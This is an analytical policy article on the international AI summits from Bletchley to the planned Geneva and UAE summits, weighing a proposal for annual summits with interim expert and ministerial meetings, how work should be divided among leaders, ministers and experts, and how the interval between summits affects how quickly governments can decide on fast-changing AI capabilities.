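# Designing a recurring international AI summit: annual summits and interim meetings

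## The AI summits since 2023 and the proposal for interim meetings

Governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028. The series has no underlying treaty, permanent staff or fixed interval. One proposal would give it more structure by holding a leaders' summit every year, with smaller meetings of experts and ministers in between to prepare decisions and follow new developments.

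An intergovernmental summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, often with ministers, at which their countries try to take a common position. Some summits are held under a treaty. For the yearly UN climate conferences, countries first agreed a convention and set up a permanent staff under it, which now organises the meetings. The AI summits have no such treaty, and the texts they end with are voluntary. A government that endorses one makes a political promise but passes no law, and it breaks no law if it later changes course. The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

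Governments negotiate and endorse a declaration together, while a chair's summary is the host's own account of the discussion and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) included the more contentious ideas from that summit. Several participants had suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course. Another suggestion was that governments might, in some circumstances, presume an AI model dangerous until someone had proven it safe. Neither idea is in the Bletchley declaration.

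Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who negotiates the wording of such texts before the summit. A secretariat is the staff who organise meetings, keep records and follow up commitments. In a troika, the previous, current and next hosts work together. The G20, a forum of large economies, uses a troika to pass on knowledge without creating a permanent institution. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), such a light arrangement can lead to irregular records and lost knowledge.

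### The series so far

| Summit | Dates | Host | Attendance | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement |
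| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Participants from over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | About 118 countries | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates | Not yet held | – |
| Summit in the United Arab Emirates | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Not yet held | – |

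The attendance figures do not all measure the same thing. The Bletchley count is firm because the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of the countries present. Only about 150 people attended, including executives and academics. The Seoul figures count the governments named in the two texts, as given in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris figure comes from the opening of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It includes companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments, so it does not show how many governments sent a delegation.

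The attendance figure for New Delhi comes from a press article, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which put the number of endorsements at 88. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) listed 89 countries and the EU. The ministry's list now includes 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Such increases are normal for a voluntary text, which governments can join late. New Zealand, for example, joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the meeting.

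### A series without a founding agreement

The governments at Bletchley did not formally establish a recurring series of summits. On the first day, the UK government announced in its press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France would host the next in-person summit in a year. In the declaration itself, the governments only mentioned "future international AI Safety Summits" and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They set no rules on who would host after France, which countries could attend, or what subject the meetings had to keep to.

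Velasco and colleagues call this a "reverse" path because the AI summits came first, and any organisation would have to grow out of them. Usually, countries create an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then convenes the summits. Starting with summits kept the early costs low and let the hosts move fast, but it may make later negotiations harder if governments decide they want rules.

In the meantime, the series has depended on countries volunteering to host. A month before the Paris summit, nobody had announced the next host. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, correctly guessed India because it was co-chair. Switzerland made the next offer unusually early. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) dates from June 2025, eight months before the New Delhi summit.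 According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss government had arranged the money by January 2026, and the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, made the formal announcement in New Delhi the following month. The United Arab Emirates announced at the same summit that it would host in 2028. It will also co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

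Hosts of consecutive summits have often worked in pairs. Britain co-hosted Seoul after holding Bletchley, India co-chaired Paris before holding New Delhi, and the Emirates will co-chair Geneva before holding their own summit. This cooperation is part of what a troika does, though no agreement requires it.

No charter fixes the summit's name, so each host has chosen its own, and the subject has changed along with the name. Britain held the AI Safety Summit and centred its agenda on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable systems that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The Seoul hosts dropped "safety" from the title but kept it as a goal, alongside innovation and inclusivity. France ran five tracks, including one on the future of work and one on innovation and culture, and placed safety inside a track on trust. India organised its summit around seven pillars, or "chakras", among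 them energy efficiency, skills and access to AI resources. The New Delhi Declaration does not use the word "frontier". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the Geneva theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with one priority for AI's opportunities and another for its safe and responsible use. According to a note in the Paris statement, that text and those of the earlier summits concern only civil uses of AI, a limit kept by custom alone.

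Support for a wider agenda predates the later hosts. At Bletchley, participants already disagreed about whether dangers at the frontier deserved more attention than present harms such as bias and false information, and many wanted to tackle both at once. Dennis and colleagues thought the broader Paris agenda could bring in rising AI powers such as India, or could dilute the work on safety and the practice of securing concrete commitments. The first effect did occur, as India went on to host the New Delhi summit, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

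The host has also decided whom to invite. Britain invited all guests to the first day of its summit and a smaller group to the second. On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders representing ten countries and the EU met the heads of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to discuss testing new models. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session in Seoul, according to the opening of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024).

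The ministers' group changed between Bletchley and Seoul. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names Mexico and New Zealand, which were not at Bletchley, and omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were. Velasco and colleagues nevertheless write that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley. The three missing governments may have attended without endorsing the statement. China's absence is the one that drew comment. Dennis and colleagues point to its absence from the Seoul Declaration, but that was the leaders' text, and China had not been in the leaders' group at Bletchley either. Its absence from the ministers' statement is more significant because it had endorsed the text that ministers agreed at Bletchley.

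In Paris, by contrast, China signed and the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). All three signed in New Delhi. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have therefore signed the same main text at two of the four summits, the first and the most recent.

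### The Oxford memo

Velasco and colleagues proposed the interim meetings in a paper (the "Oxford memo") from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The memo is dated January 2025, and they published it online on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit opened. They wrote it for officials who had to decide what the summit series should become, and describe it as a practical guide, "not an academic research paper".

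The paper has thirty authors, some of whom were directly involved in the summits. Henry de Zoete advised the British prime minister on AI until July 2024, led the government's work on AI, including the Bletchley summit, and was Britain's co-lead sherpa for Seoul. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, at Bletchley to lead an international report on the state of the science. Five authors work at Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University, and two work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose conduct the summits try to influence. The Oxford group also held a workshop where organisers of the earlier summits described how they had run them.

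The memo is therefore a good source on how a summit comes together, but a weaker one on how well the first summits went, because some of its authors are judging their own work when they call Bletchley and Seoul successful. It has thirty authors and warns that "authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation". The memo gives reasons for holding interim meetings and lists their advantages and drawbacks, but it reports no trial because no one had yet run the AI summits on that plan.

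They start from the view that the series should keep its focus on advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. They recommend an annual summit with interim meetings, rather than annual summits with looser working groups between them or a summit about every six months. An interim meeting is a scheduled meeting of governments between two summits. It would bring together a core group, a limited set of countries with advanced AI industries or institutes, to discuss technical progress, follow up on earlier promises and prepare material for the leaders. The annual host could hold it at home, online or in another country.

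The memo describes the proposed interim meetings in three different ways. The summary refers to "interim technical-ministerial meetings", in the plural, the detailed discussion describes a single meeting for technical talks, and the concluding table lists experts and ministers. At an expert meeting, technical officials and scientists can assess evidence and draft options. A ministerial meeting can settle some of those options, because ministers can commit their departments. The memo does not specify whether a year needs one or both kinds of meeting, or in what order.

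In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series still ran on informal arrangements, with an ad hoc secretariat and agendas driven by the host. They renewed the case for technical meetings to complement the summits.

Interim meetings are supposed to solve the problem that presidents and prime ministers, who can commit a whole government, meet too rarely to keep up with developments in AI. Before leaders make commitments on something like how to test an AI model, they need a text that their sherpas have already agreed with other capitals, and that takes time. To secure China's participation in the Paris summit, France arranged a joint declaration by the two countries' presidents nine months ahead, and its summit team travelled to Beijing in November 2024, three months before the opening. Dennis and colleagues note that China's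 bureaucracy needs longer lead times than most.

Experts can meet online at short notice and judge how serious a new test result is, but their conclusions don't commit a government. Ministers can commit their own departments, but not always the rest of the cabinet. Questions about a new AI system have to get from the experts to the people who can act on them while the text for the next summit can still be changed.

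## Deciding which work needs leaders, ministers or experts

Most summit promises involve several jobs. If governments promise to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, somebody has to design the test, somebody has to pay for it, and somebody has to make a reluctant agency or company cooperate. Different people are good at these jobs, so an organiser should split each promise into parts before assigning them to leaders, ministers or experts. The organiser can assign most parts by asking who has the authority to promise them, how much technical knowledge they need, how quickly they go out of date, and whether public attention helps or harms agreement.

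Authority is the first consideration because it sets the lowest level at which the work can finish. Ministers can't always commit other departments, so a promise that also involves the intelligence services probably needs the head of government. Even leaders can't guarantee that a parliament will pass a law. EU representatives also need the support of the member states. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the member states voted on 5 and 6 February, a few days before the summit opened, on whether to endorse the Paris statement. All were in favour, but a serious change to the text in Paris might have meant asking them again.

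Work that depends on a measurement should begin with experts, even if leaders will finish it. Sherpas are good at finding wording that ten governments can accept, but most of them can't tell whether a test measures the right thing.

Details that date quickly are a poor fit for a leaders' text, because leaders may not return to it for a year or more. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account of the New Delhi summit by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes discussions there about models that score so highly on existing tests that the tests stop being informative. Leaders who wrote a particular test into a declaration could soon be committed to one that every new model passes. They would do better to endorse a duty and name the body that keeps the test current.

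Public attention helps governments secure commitments but usually doesn't help experts with measurement. Velasco and colleagues argue that a high-profile host gives sherpas leverage, because they can use the summit's visibility to get real commitments from other governments. The same visibility makes it awkward for an expert to admit that a national test doesn't work, and publishing some results would help attackers.

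The working rule is to give each piece of work to the lowest level with the authority to finish it. This would have kept some minor items out of past summit texts. At Bletchley, the leaders' group planned to explore secondments between governments, which the heads of testing institutes could have arranged with a minister's approval. In New Delhi, governments used part of their main declaration to take note of a playbook on training workers.

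### What each level agreed at Bletchley

The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists eight roundtables for delegates on the first day at Bletchley. Four covered risks, including the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

The 28 countries and the EU agreed and published the Bletchley Declaration on the same day as the roundtables, so the discussions there can have had little influence on its wording. In the text published by the UK government, they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, including tools for safety testing, but did not promise to test any particular model.

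On the second day, while the leaders' group discussed testing with the companies, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, reconvened the other ministers. According to the UK government's statement of the leaders' session, governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in public testing, share results with countries where a model would be used, and work towards common methods. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their models' safety. Matt Warman, a former British digital minister, told PoliticsHome (2024) that the second day's agreement was "much deeper" and all about national security.

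The report on the state of the science went to the wider group. All the countries present supported it, and according to the UK chair's summary, digital ministers committed to working on it together.

This was a sensible division. A scientific report needs money and nominated experts, which ministries can supply, and more countries are likely to trust the findings if they took part. Testing unreleased models involves national security and required the agreement of the companies that controlled them. A small meeting could handle that more easily, though it meant leaving China out of the testing plan.

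Bletchley had no separate expert meeting to draft a method in advance, so the leaders' group could only plan to "work towards" shared methods and develop standards "in due course", with no deadline and no joint body to write them. Participants also discussed a bolder idea, "gates" that a model would have to pass before release once it reached a certain level of capability, but put it off to future sessions. This idea also depended on a shared method, because governments can't operate such a gate until they agree how to measure the capability.

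### Paris and New Delhi

France and India did prepare for the Paris summit. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of a working group, describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group mapped the subjects that AI governance might cover, from safety frameworks to linguistic diversity and the future of work. The co-chairs described its exchanges on making national standards and policies compatible as important but "inconclusive".

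*France's AI Action Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 1,000 participants at the summit itself. CSIS judges that this size made consensus much harder, but it suited France's aim of attracting investment, and the government announced more than €109 billion in commitments. The final statement's 61 signatories, including regional blocs, agreed on a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

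The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Satisfying both countries would have been difficult, because more detail on global governance might have pleased the United Kingdom but would probably have given the United States another reason to refuse.

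The New Delhi summit was larger still. Brookings reports that India opened it to 300,000 people and describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Attendees quoted in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) found it far more accessible than earlier summits, but said it had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration when it was adopted, and finds no concrete commitments in it. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments "take note" of voluntary projects and documents six times.

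They did not mention frontier AI, although company heads at the summit were saying that little time remained. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away (Fortune, 2026). He thought such a system would eventually run a major company better than any executive, and he called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could arrive within five years. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports his estimate and also found the companies' new pledges milder than those from Seoul.

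Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the American delegation, said on 20 February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States nevertheless endorsed the declaration released the next day. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, so the endorsement is weak evidence of any new American interest in common rules.

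Leaders had little to do with the declaration's wording. A revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date in the declaration's opening. The final text differs mainly in small language corrections, and the paragraphs on security and trust are identical. IAPS puts the number of heads of state at more than 20, so most of the 86 countries endorsed the declaration without their leader present. Their absence hardly mattered, because taking note of a voluntary project doesn't require a president's authority.

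### Too little preparation or too little political will

These texts may be thin because nobody had prepared a technical proposal precise enough for leaders to endorse. Or the governments whose agreement mattered most may not have wanted to make promises about advanced AI, however well prepared the proposal was.

Negotiating drafts would help to distinguish poor preparation from a lack of will. If poor preparation was the cause, early drafts should contain safety promises that grew vaguer as officials failed to agree on definitions or measurements. Governments would say they could sign once a method existed, and would sign when it did. If they lacked the will, they would leave the subject out from the start or remove it on principle, even when a usable method was available. The best test would be to give leaders a finished technical proposal and record why each government accepted or refused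 it. The published texts of the four summits contain no such case.

The evidence on New Delhi points mostly to a lack of will. The draft of 10 February already left out frontier AI, though it was a revision and an earlier version may have contained more. Safety experts had also met beforehand. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) announces an event of the summit's own safety working group at IIT Madras, an Indian technical university, ten weeks before the declaration. In the declaration, governments recognised a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks but did not promise to use it. Leaders also had options to choose from, because a new edition of the international scientific report, published before the summit, covered thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a specific precaution if a model reaches a specific ability.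 But Brookings notes that the report is frank about immature benchmarks and gaps in the evidence, so more technical work might still have helped.

The American record is perhaps the clearest sign of this. The United States joined the Bletchley testing plan in 2023, before the first scientific report existed. The report was out by the Paris summit, but a new administration had taken office and refused to sign a much softer statement. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had gone to Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

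Paris as a whole is harder to judge. Better preparation might have met the British objection, taken at face value, and the working group's inconclusive talks on standards suggest that technical work remained. But neither better preparation nor more technical work would have removed the American objection.

"Too little will" is also slightly unfair to hosts who wanted something else. Brookings attributes the turn away from safety partly to countries that want access to AI and fear exclusion from it. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the digital policy research lab DFRLab, points out that earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. But that doesn't explain why frontier AI disappeared as a topic, since governments at Bletchley and Seoul discussed it at length while also agreeing only voluntary texts.

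Interim meetings can fix a lack of preparation. Experts can turn a vague plan for shared methods into a specific method, and ministers can find out what it would cost, but neither group can make a head of government want the result. Velasco and colleagues recommend interim meetings but write that sustaining governments' commitment will matter more than any particular institutional design.

Good preparation might itself create some political will. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, written before Seoul, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments notice how seriously others take a forum and respond in kind, so visible progress could raise everyone's ambition. Several of them later co-wrote the Oxford memo. The mechanism is plausible, but they give no example of a forum where it worked, and they expect passivity to spread in the same way. A well-prepared interim meeting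 might win over a hesitant government, but it is much less likely to change the mind of one that objects to international governance in principle. It would still make the reason for a refusal easier to see, because a government presented with a finished method could no longer blame missing technical work.

### One item taken through all the levels

One possible agenda item is a common method for testing whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks. The item follows from what governments agreed at Bletchley, but the example below is hypothetical.

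| Part of the work | Who can promise it | Technical knowledge | Goes out of date | Public attention | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the test | No political promise needed | High | Within months | Harmful, as details may help attackers | Experts |
| Fund it and order its use | The responsible ministers | Moderate | With each budget | Makes little difference | Ministers |
| Get access to unreleased models | Companies, or ministers where the law allows | Moderate | With each new model | Helps to get a company's promise, harms talks on details | Ministers and companies |
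| Share alarming results | Heads of government | Low | Over several years | Helpful | Leaders |

The experts might choose to test whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help. They then have to decide what defences the network has, what tools the model gets, how long it may run, whether the developer's safeguards are switched on and how many attempts to make. The number of attempts alone could lead two competent institutes to give their governments opposite answers about the same model. Suppose the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An institute that tries once has an 80% chance of seeing a failure, while one that tries ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one success.

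Experts can prevent this by agreeing at their meeting to report the success rate over a fixed number of attempts. They should also agree when to replace the test, because models will become too capable for it. Ministers then need a short paper with the proposed method, its cost and any disagreement that the experts couldn't resolve.

Ministers can pay for the staff and computing power, tell their national institutes to use the method, and arrange access to models before release. But they may lack the authority to share results. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, the intelligence services will want a say in who hears about it, and a technology minister doesn't usually control them.

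That leaves a fairly small decision for leaders. They could endorse a threshold and promise that, if a model crosses it, the government that ran the test will warn the others within, say, three days. At Bletchley, governments planned to share results where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which let each decide when to share. A duty to warn by a deadline would give them less discretion. The threshold's value should go in an annex that experts revise and ministers approve, so that leaders don't have to meet again whenever the test changes.

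If governments skip the expert meeting, leaders can promise to act on "dangerous" models while each country measures danger differently. Anyone who would rather not act can then rely on the results of an institute that tested a model only once. The Bletchley plan had this weakness.

Without the ministers, the method may be sound and the declaration clear, but no institute has the staff, models or instruction to run the test. The Paris working group had a similar problem when it compiled a review of AI governance initiatives from what organisations said about themselves. The rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify these claims, according to Singh and Verdier, and chose not to publish the review.

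Leaving out leaders does less damage at first. Brookings reports that the American testing centre still convenes the international network of AI safety institutes, even though the White House rejects global governance. Institutes can keep comparing methods, and ministers can keep funding them. But an official with an alarming result would have no standing permission to warn another country and might have to ask for it during an emergency. While Washington holds to its position of February 2026, governments may get no more than a shared method without a duty to warn.

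## Setting the interval between summits

Even a well-prepared text has to wait for a meeting that can adopt it, so the interval between summits limits how quickly governments can respond together. Velasco and colleagues compared three schedules. In the first, leaders meet once a year and officials work in between through virtual meetings (perhaps every three months) and temporary working groups. In the second, leaders meet about every six months, but the organisers can move a date after consulting the main participants. They recommend the third, a yearly summit with an interim meeting of the core group, which would also discuss an interim scientific report.

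| Schedule | Advantages, according to Velasco and colleagues | Drawbacks, according to Velasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annual summit with continuing virtual work | Predictable rhythm; detailed work between summits; flexible formats; lower burden on organisers | May respond too slowly to very rapid developments; loses momentum unless governments stay active between summits |
| Flexible summits about every six months | More frequent high-level contact; dates can follow changes in AI; hosts can adapt a summit to a specific issue | Uncertainty if dates move often; needs careful coordination; may still burden organisers and participants heavily |
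| Annual summit with an interim meeting | Combines political attention with detailed technical talks; a place to present new science; regular contact within the core group | Could create two tiers of countries; needs clear criteria for attendance; more complex to plan |

These are qualitative judgements, with no estimate of what each schedule would cost or how long a decision would take under it. The first and third options are also more alike than the memo's comparison suggests, because it describes the interim meeting as in person, while the main text lets the host hold it online. An online meeting of experts halfway through the year would differ little from one of the first option's quarterly virtual meetings unless it had the authority to make decisions.

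Velasco and colleagues did not consider a summit every two years, which would give hosts more time to prepare, give governments more time to keep a promise before reporting on it, and halve the number of trips. But a government's policy can reverse in two years. On a two-year schedule from Bletchley, the second summit would have fallen in November 2025. There would have been no summit in 2024, the only full year after Bletchley when the American administration that had joined its testing plan was still in office.

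### The gaps so far

Only the first gap between summits was close to six months, and each later one has been longer. Velasco and colleagues nevertheless describe a summit every six months as the series' current practice.

| Summits | Days between opening days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 202 | 6.6 |
| Seoul to Paris | 265 | 8.7 |
| Paris to New Delhi | 371 | 12.2 |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 490 | 16.1 |

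The last figure uses the opening date of 21 June 2027, which Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) gave in July 2026, almost a year ahead.

Four gaps are weak evidence of a trend, and the steady growth appears only if Seoul, which the British government had announced as a "mini virtual summit", counts as a full summit. If Seoul was an interim meeting, the gaps between full summits are 467, 371 and 490 days. The current gap is the longest on either count. If Seoul was an interim meeting, the first cycle also looked a lot like the schedule that Velasco and colleagues recommend, in which a smaller meeting follows a summit by about half a year and comes before the next summit. The series has held no such smaller meeting since.

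Each host chose a date that suited it, so nobody could know in advance how long "until the next summit" would be. The 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates could open between six and eighteen months after the Geneva summit, depending on the month.

The uncertain interval matters for promises that use the next summit as a deadline. In Seoul, governments got AI companies to promise to present their risk management frameworks in Paris, nearly nine months later. If the companies had promised in New Delhi to present them at the next summit, they would have had sixteen months. As long as the interval is uncertain, governments should write a calendar date into a promise instead of "the next summit".

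### How much AI changes between summits

The length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of forty experts. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

This figure is based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025. The horizon describes how difficult a task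 the agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes much faster than the human.

If this capacity doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*).

| Interval between summits | Growth if capacity doubles every 7 months | Growth if capacity doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 16 months (New Delhi to Geneva) | 4.9 times | 16 times |
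| 24 months | 10.8 times | 64 times |

The recent trend is nearer the fast end. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. A chart in the UN panel's report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months, shortening to 4.6 months from October 2024. At 4.6 months, capacity would grow about elevenfold between New Delhi and Geneva. An index of roughly forty benchmarks in the same chart has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so the acceleration isn't limited to METR's tasks.

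Newer work mostly supports the doubling time but weakens what one can conclude from it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results are reassuring for the table above, which uses only the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger human experts, which could bias the results.

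A sixteenfold increase in task length does not mean a sixteenfold increase in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. An agent can therefore go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in task length thus required little improvement in ability. Above 30 minutes, where the leading models now are, each doubling in length raises difficulty more consistently.

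The most serious objection is that METR's trend may not hold for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the growth factors would be unchanged. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but if the slower growth continues, a doubling time of four months is too short for everyday research work, and seven months may be too.

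METR's researchers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. They introduced a larger set in January 2026, and by May they had added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. They had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A good set of tests lasted about three months, less than half the shortest gap between two summits.

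Leaders can't solve this by meeting more often. To keep growth between summits to a single doubling, they would have to meet every four to seven months for as long as the trend lasts. A better basis for the interval is how long governments can safely wait for a joint decision.

### How long a new problem waits for a decision

Suppose a new model turns out to be able to break into well-defended networks, and several governments want to respond together. The decision delay is the time from that discovery to the first meeting that is prepared and authorised to act on it. It depends on the interval between meetings and on the agenda deadline, the date after which it is too late to prepare a new subject for a given meeting.

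If a summit opens every 1 January, the agenda deadline might be four months earlier, on 1 September. A problem that appears on 31 August would then be discussed four months later, but one that appears on 2 September would miss the deadline and not be discussed until the summit after next, sixteen months later.

In general, with meetings every *T* months and a deadline *L* months before each, the shortest wait is *L* and the longest is *T* + *L*. If the event is equally likely to happen at any time, the average wait is halfway between them, at *T*/2 + *L*. For the annual summit in the example, that gives an average of 10 months and a maximum of 16.

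The four-month deadline is a fairly modest assumption. France began securing China's participation nine months before the Paris summit. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that six months of consultations preceded the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. Every extra month of preparation adds a month to both the average and the maximum.

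If the organisers add an interim meeting on 1 July with an agenda deadline only one month before, problems that appear between 1 September and 1 June go to that meeting and wait one to ten months. Problems that appear between 1 June and 1 September go to the January summit and wait four to seven months. Both groups wait 5.5 months on average, and the longest wait is ten months.

But this holds only if the July meeting has the authority to make decisions. If experts and ministers can only discuss the problem and pass it on, the decision must still wait for the leaders, and the delay stays at 10 months on average and 16 at most. A meeting without authority could still help a little by preparing the text early. If that moved the summit's deadline from four months beforehand to three, the average delay would fall to 9 months and the maximum to 15.

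| Schedule | Agenda deadline | Average delay | Longest delay | Growth in AI task capacity during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit every two years | 4 months | 16 months | 28 months | 16 to 128 times |
| Summit every 16 months, as between New Delhi and Geneva | 4 months | 12 months | 20 months | 7 to 32 times |
| Annual summit, with or without virtual working groups | 4 months | 10 months | 16 months | 4.9 to 16 times |
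| Summit every six months | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months | 2.7 to 5.7 times |
| Annual summit with an interim meeting that may decide | 4 months for the summit, 1 for the interim meeting | 5.5 months | 10 months | 2.7 to 5.7 times |

A second leaders' summit each year has the same longest delay as an interim meeting with authority, but a longer average delay, because leaders need four months of preparation each time. If summits were six months apart, sherpas would spend two thirds of the year in the final stage of preparing for one. By the formula, cutting a month from preparation shortens the average delay by a month, while cutting a month from the interval shortens it by only half a month. Organisers who want faster decisions should therefore consider a later agenda deadline before they add another summit.

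Mid-May would be a slightly better date for the interim meeting than July. Problems that appear just after the summit's September deadline wait the longest, and the earlier date would cut that delay from 10 months to 8.5. The average delay would barely change, at 5.3 months. Meeting earlier would also leave more time to work the results into the leaders' text before September.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats events as random, although companies choose when to release their AI models. Real deadlines are softer, because leaders can reopen a text in the last week if they care enough, and in an emergency they can arrange a call without waiting for a meeting. The model also assumes that the first prepared meeting settles the matter, but a real dispute may take several. It treats all problems as equally hard to prepare and equally within the ministers' powers. At the interim meeting, ministers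 could order national institutes to use a new test, but a promise to share intelligence would probably still have to wait for the leaders.

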